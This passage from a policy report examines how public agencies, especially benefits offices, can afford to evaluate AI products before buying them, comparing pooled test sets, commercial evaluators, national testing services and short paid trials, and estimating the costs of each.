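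Governments in low- and middle-income countries spend about $5.4 trillion a year on purchases, or 13% of GDP on average, according to the Center for Global Development's *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services* (2026). AI is still a small share of this but is likely to grow, and the centre is developing tools to help these governments buy better products. The centre's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) warns that high public debt leaves little room for costly AI industrial policies. A large testing programme would compete for the same money.

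Lower wages make labelling cheaper but may not reduce the other costs much. If experts earn $6 an hour, labelling and settling disagreements cost $1,500 instead of $15,000. But if engineers still charge international rates, the whole test still costs $9,500, mostly for engineering. Governments in lower-wage countries would therefore gain most from sharing the software that runs and scores a test. They would still need their own letters as test material, particularly in languages that few public benchmarks cover.

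Advice on method is easier to share. The Center for Global Development's *How Five Organizations Evaluate Their AI Tools* (2026) introduces case studies for a playbook that the centre and two partners published for development organisations. A playbook can help a buyer avoid some mistakes in designing a test, but the buyer still needs secret test items and staff to label them.

### Sharing a test set

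Small buyers that do similar work can split the cost. Suppose ten benefits agencies build a set of 1,000 letters. At the same rates, labelling costs $40,000, settling disagreements costs $10,000 and engineering costs $8,000. The total is $58,000, or $5,800 for each agency. Each gets a margin of error of about 2 points for little more than the price of a 50-letter test. One operator can run the letters once and weight the scores by each agency's mix of post. If the agencies have different rules for mixed letters, they also need separate answers for those letters.

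A pool gives vendors more reason to care about its results. The ten agencies' contracts, at $104,000 each, are together worth over $1 million a year. A small firm that sells only to benefits agencies might improve how its product reads handwriting for that much business, though it would hardly matter to a large developer.

The same money makes the letters more worth obtaining, and more people can leak them. If each member independently has a 1% chance of a leak in a year, a pool of ten has about a 10% chance of at least one leak, and a pool of 50 about 39%. A leak also spoils the test for every member.

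The pool can avoid most of this extra risk by giving the letters to a single operator with no ties to vendors. Members would see only their own letters and results. Each member should also keep 50 letters out of the pool to check that the pooled score applies to its own post. If a product does well on the pool but much worse on the letters several members kept back, the operator should look for a leak.

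A pool can also spread one mistake to all its members. If ten agencies use the same faulty answer key, they may all buy the wrong product. The Federation of American Scientists makes a similar point about cooperative purchasing, in which one state negotiates a contract and others adopt it. This saves effort but can lock many governments into the same terms.

Health care organisations have begun to plan shared testing. *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (Axios, 2024) reported that the Coalition for Health AI was creating a network of "assurance labs" to validate products and track their performance. The coalition's members included technology companies as well as health systems, so a hospital would need to know who paid for each lab. In *Learning at the Speed of AI*, McDonnell (2026) argues for standing clinical trial networks that could test one health AI product after another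 without setting up a new trial each time. These networks would also measure effects on patients, which a set of old records cannot do. McDonnell acknowledges that their funding and governance need more work.

### Using someone else's test

A buyer without a suitable pool can use outside testers. They differ in cost, in how closely their tests match the buyer's work, and in how independent they are of the vendor.

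| Option | Cost to the buyer | Fit with its work | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared set | About $6,000 in the example | Good if members do similar work | High if no vendor pays |
| Commercial evaluator's ranking | Often free to read | Usually poor | Depends on who else pays the evaluator |
| Commercial test on the buyer's data | Evaluator's fee plus expert time | Good | Depends on who else pays the evaluator |
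| Vendor's testing tool | Saves some engineering | Good if the buyer supplies the items | Low |
| National testing service | Staff time to prepare the data | Good only for tasks it accepts | High |
| Short paid trial | Vendor's fee plus checking | Very good | Fairly high if the buyer does the scoring |

Commercial evaluators such as Scale AI have private test questions, and a buyer can use their rankings to make a shortlist. But a ranking on programming tasks will not show which product reads claims letters best. An evaluator can build a test from the agency's letters instead, but someone who knows the agency's rules still has to write the answers. The agency should ask for a list of the evaluator's clients to check that no bidder is among them.

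The agency could consider using a vendor's own testing tool, which could save a few thousand dollars in engineering. It should use the tool only to collect the products' answers, and score them on its own computer so that the answer key stays secret. It should also have all bidders' products sort the letters under the same conditions, which one bidder's tool may not allow.

National testing services offer the most independence at the lowest price, but few buyers can use them yet. NIST's AITE tests models on data that outside organisations provide. NIST (2026) expects to accept only a very limited number of new tests in the first phase, and will choose them partly by how easy they are to add and how much impact they might have. Agencies that propose a test together would probably have a better chance of acceptance than one agency alone. NIST's *FAQs* say that NIST will protect the data as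 controlled government information, and that results may not carry over to other data and tasks. The vendor also has to submit its model, and the agency would still need to test the complete product as it is served to the agency.

In March 2026, GSA and NIST announced another shared effort to develop more consistent tests for AI on the USAi platform. The effort is for federal agencies, so a city or state benefits office could at most borrow its methods.

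### A short paid trial

In a trial, the product sorts real post for a few weeks while clerks still decide where each letter goes. The letters are new, so no vendor can have trained on them, and the agency sees how the product works with its own scanners and staff. At 20 cents a letter, four weeks cost $8,000. Having one expert check 300 random letters, at 20 minutes each, adds $6,000.

At $14,000, a trial is cheaper than a private test of one product. But separate trials of four products would cost $56,000, while one private test set can be used for all four at little extra cost. Separate trials are also harder to compare, since one bidder's trial might fall in the weeks after a change in benefit rules, when appeals are unusually common. A trial is therefore best for a product that has already passed a small private test.

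The vendor may give the agency special treatment, as it might in a private test. The vendor also receives 40,000 real letters, so the contract needs the same ban on keeping them or training on them. A low price is no reason to relax this ban. *Paying for clinical AI* points out that when a vendor gains the right to use hospital data commercially, a smaller bill can hide the value of that data.

For a $50,000 contract, the agency could choose two products from public rankings, test both on 50 letters for about $5,000, and run a one-week trial of the better one. The contract should let the agency cancel without penalty if the product fails the trial. Otherwise the agency may discover a problem only after committing to pay for the full term.
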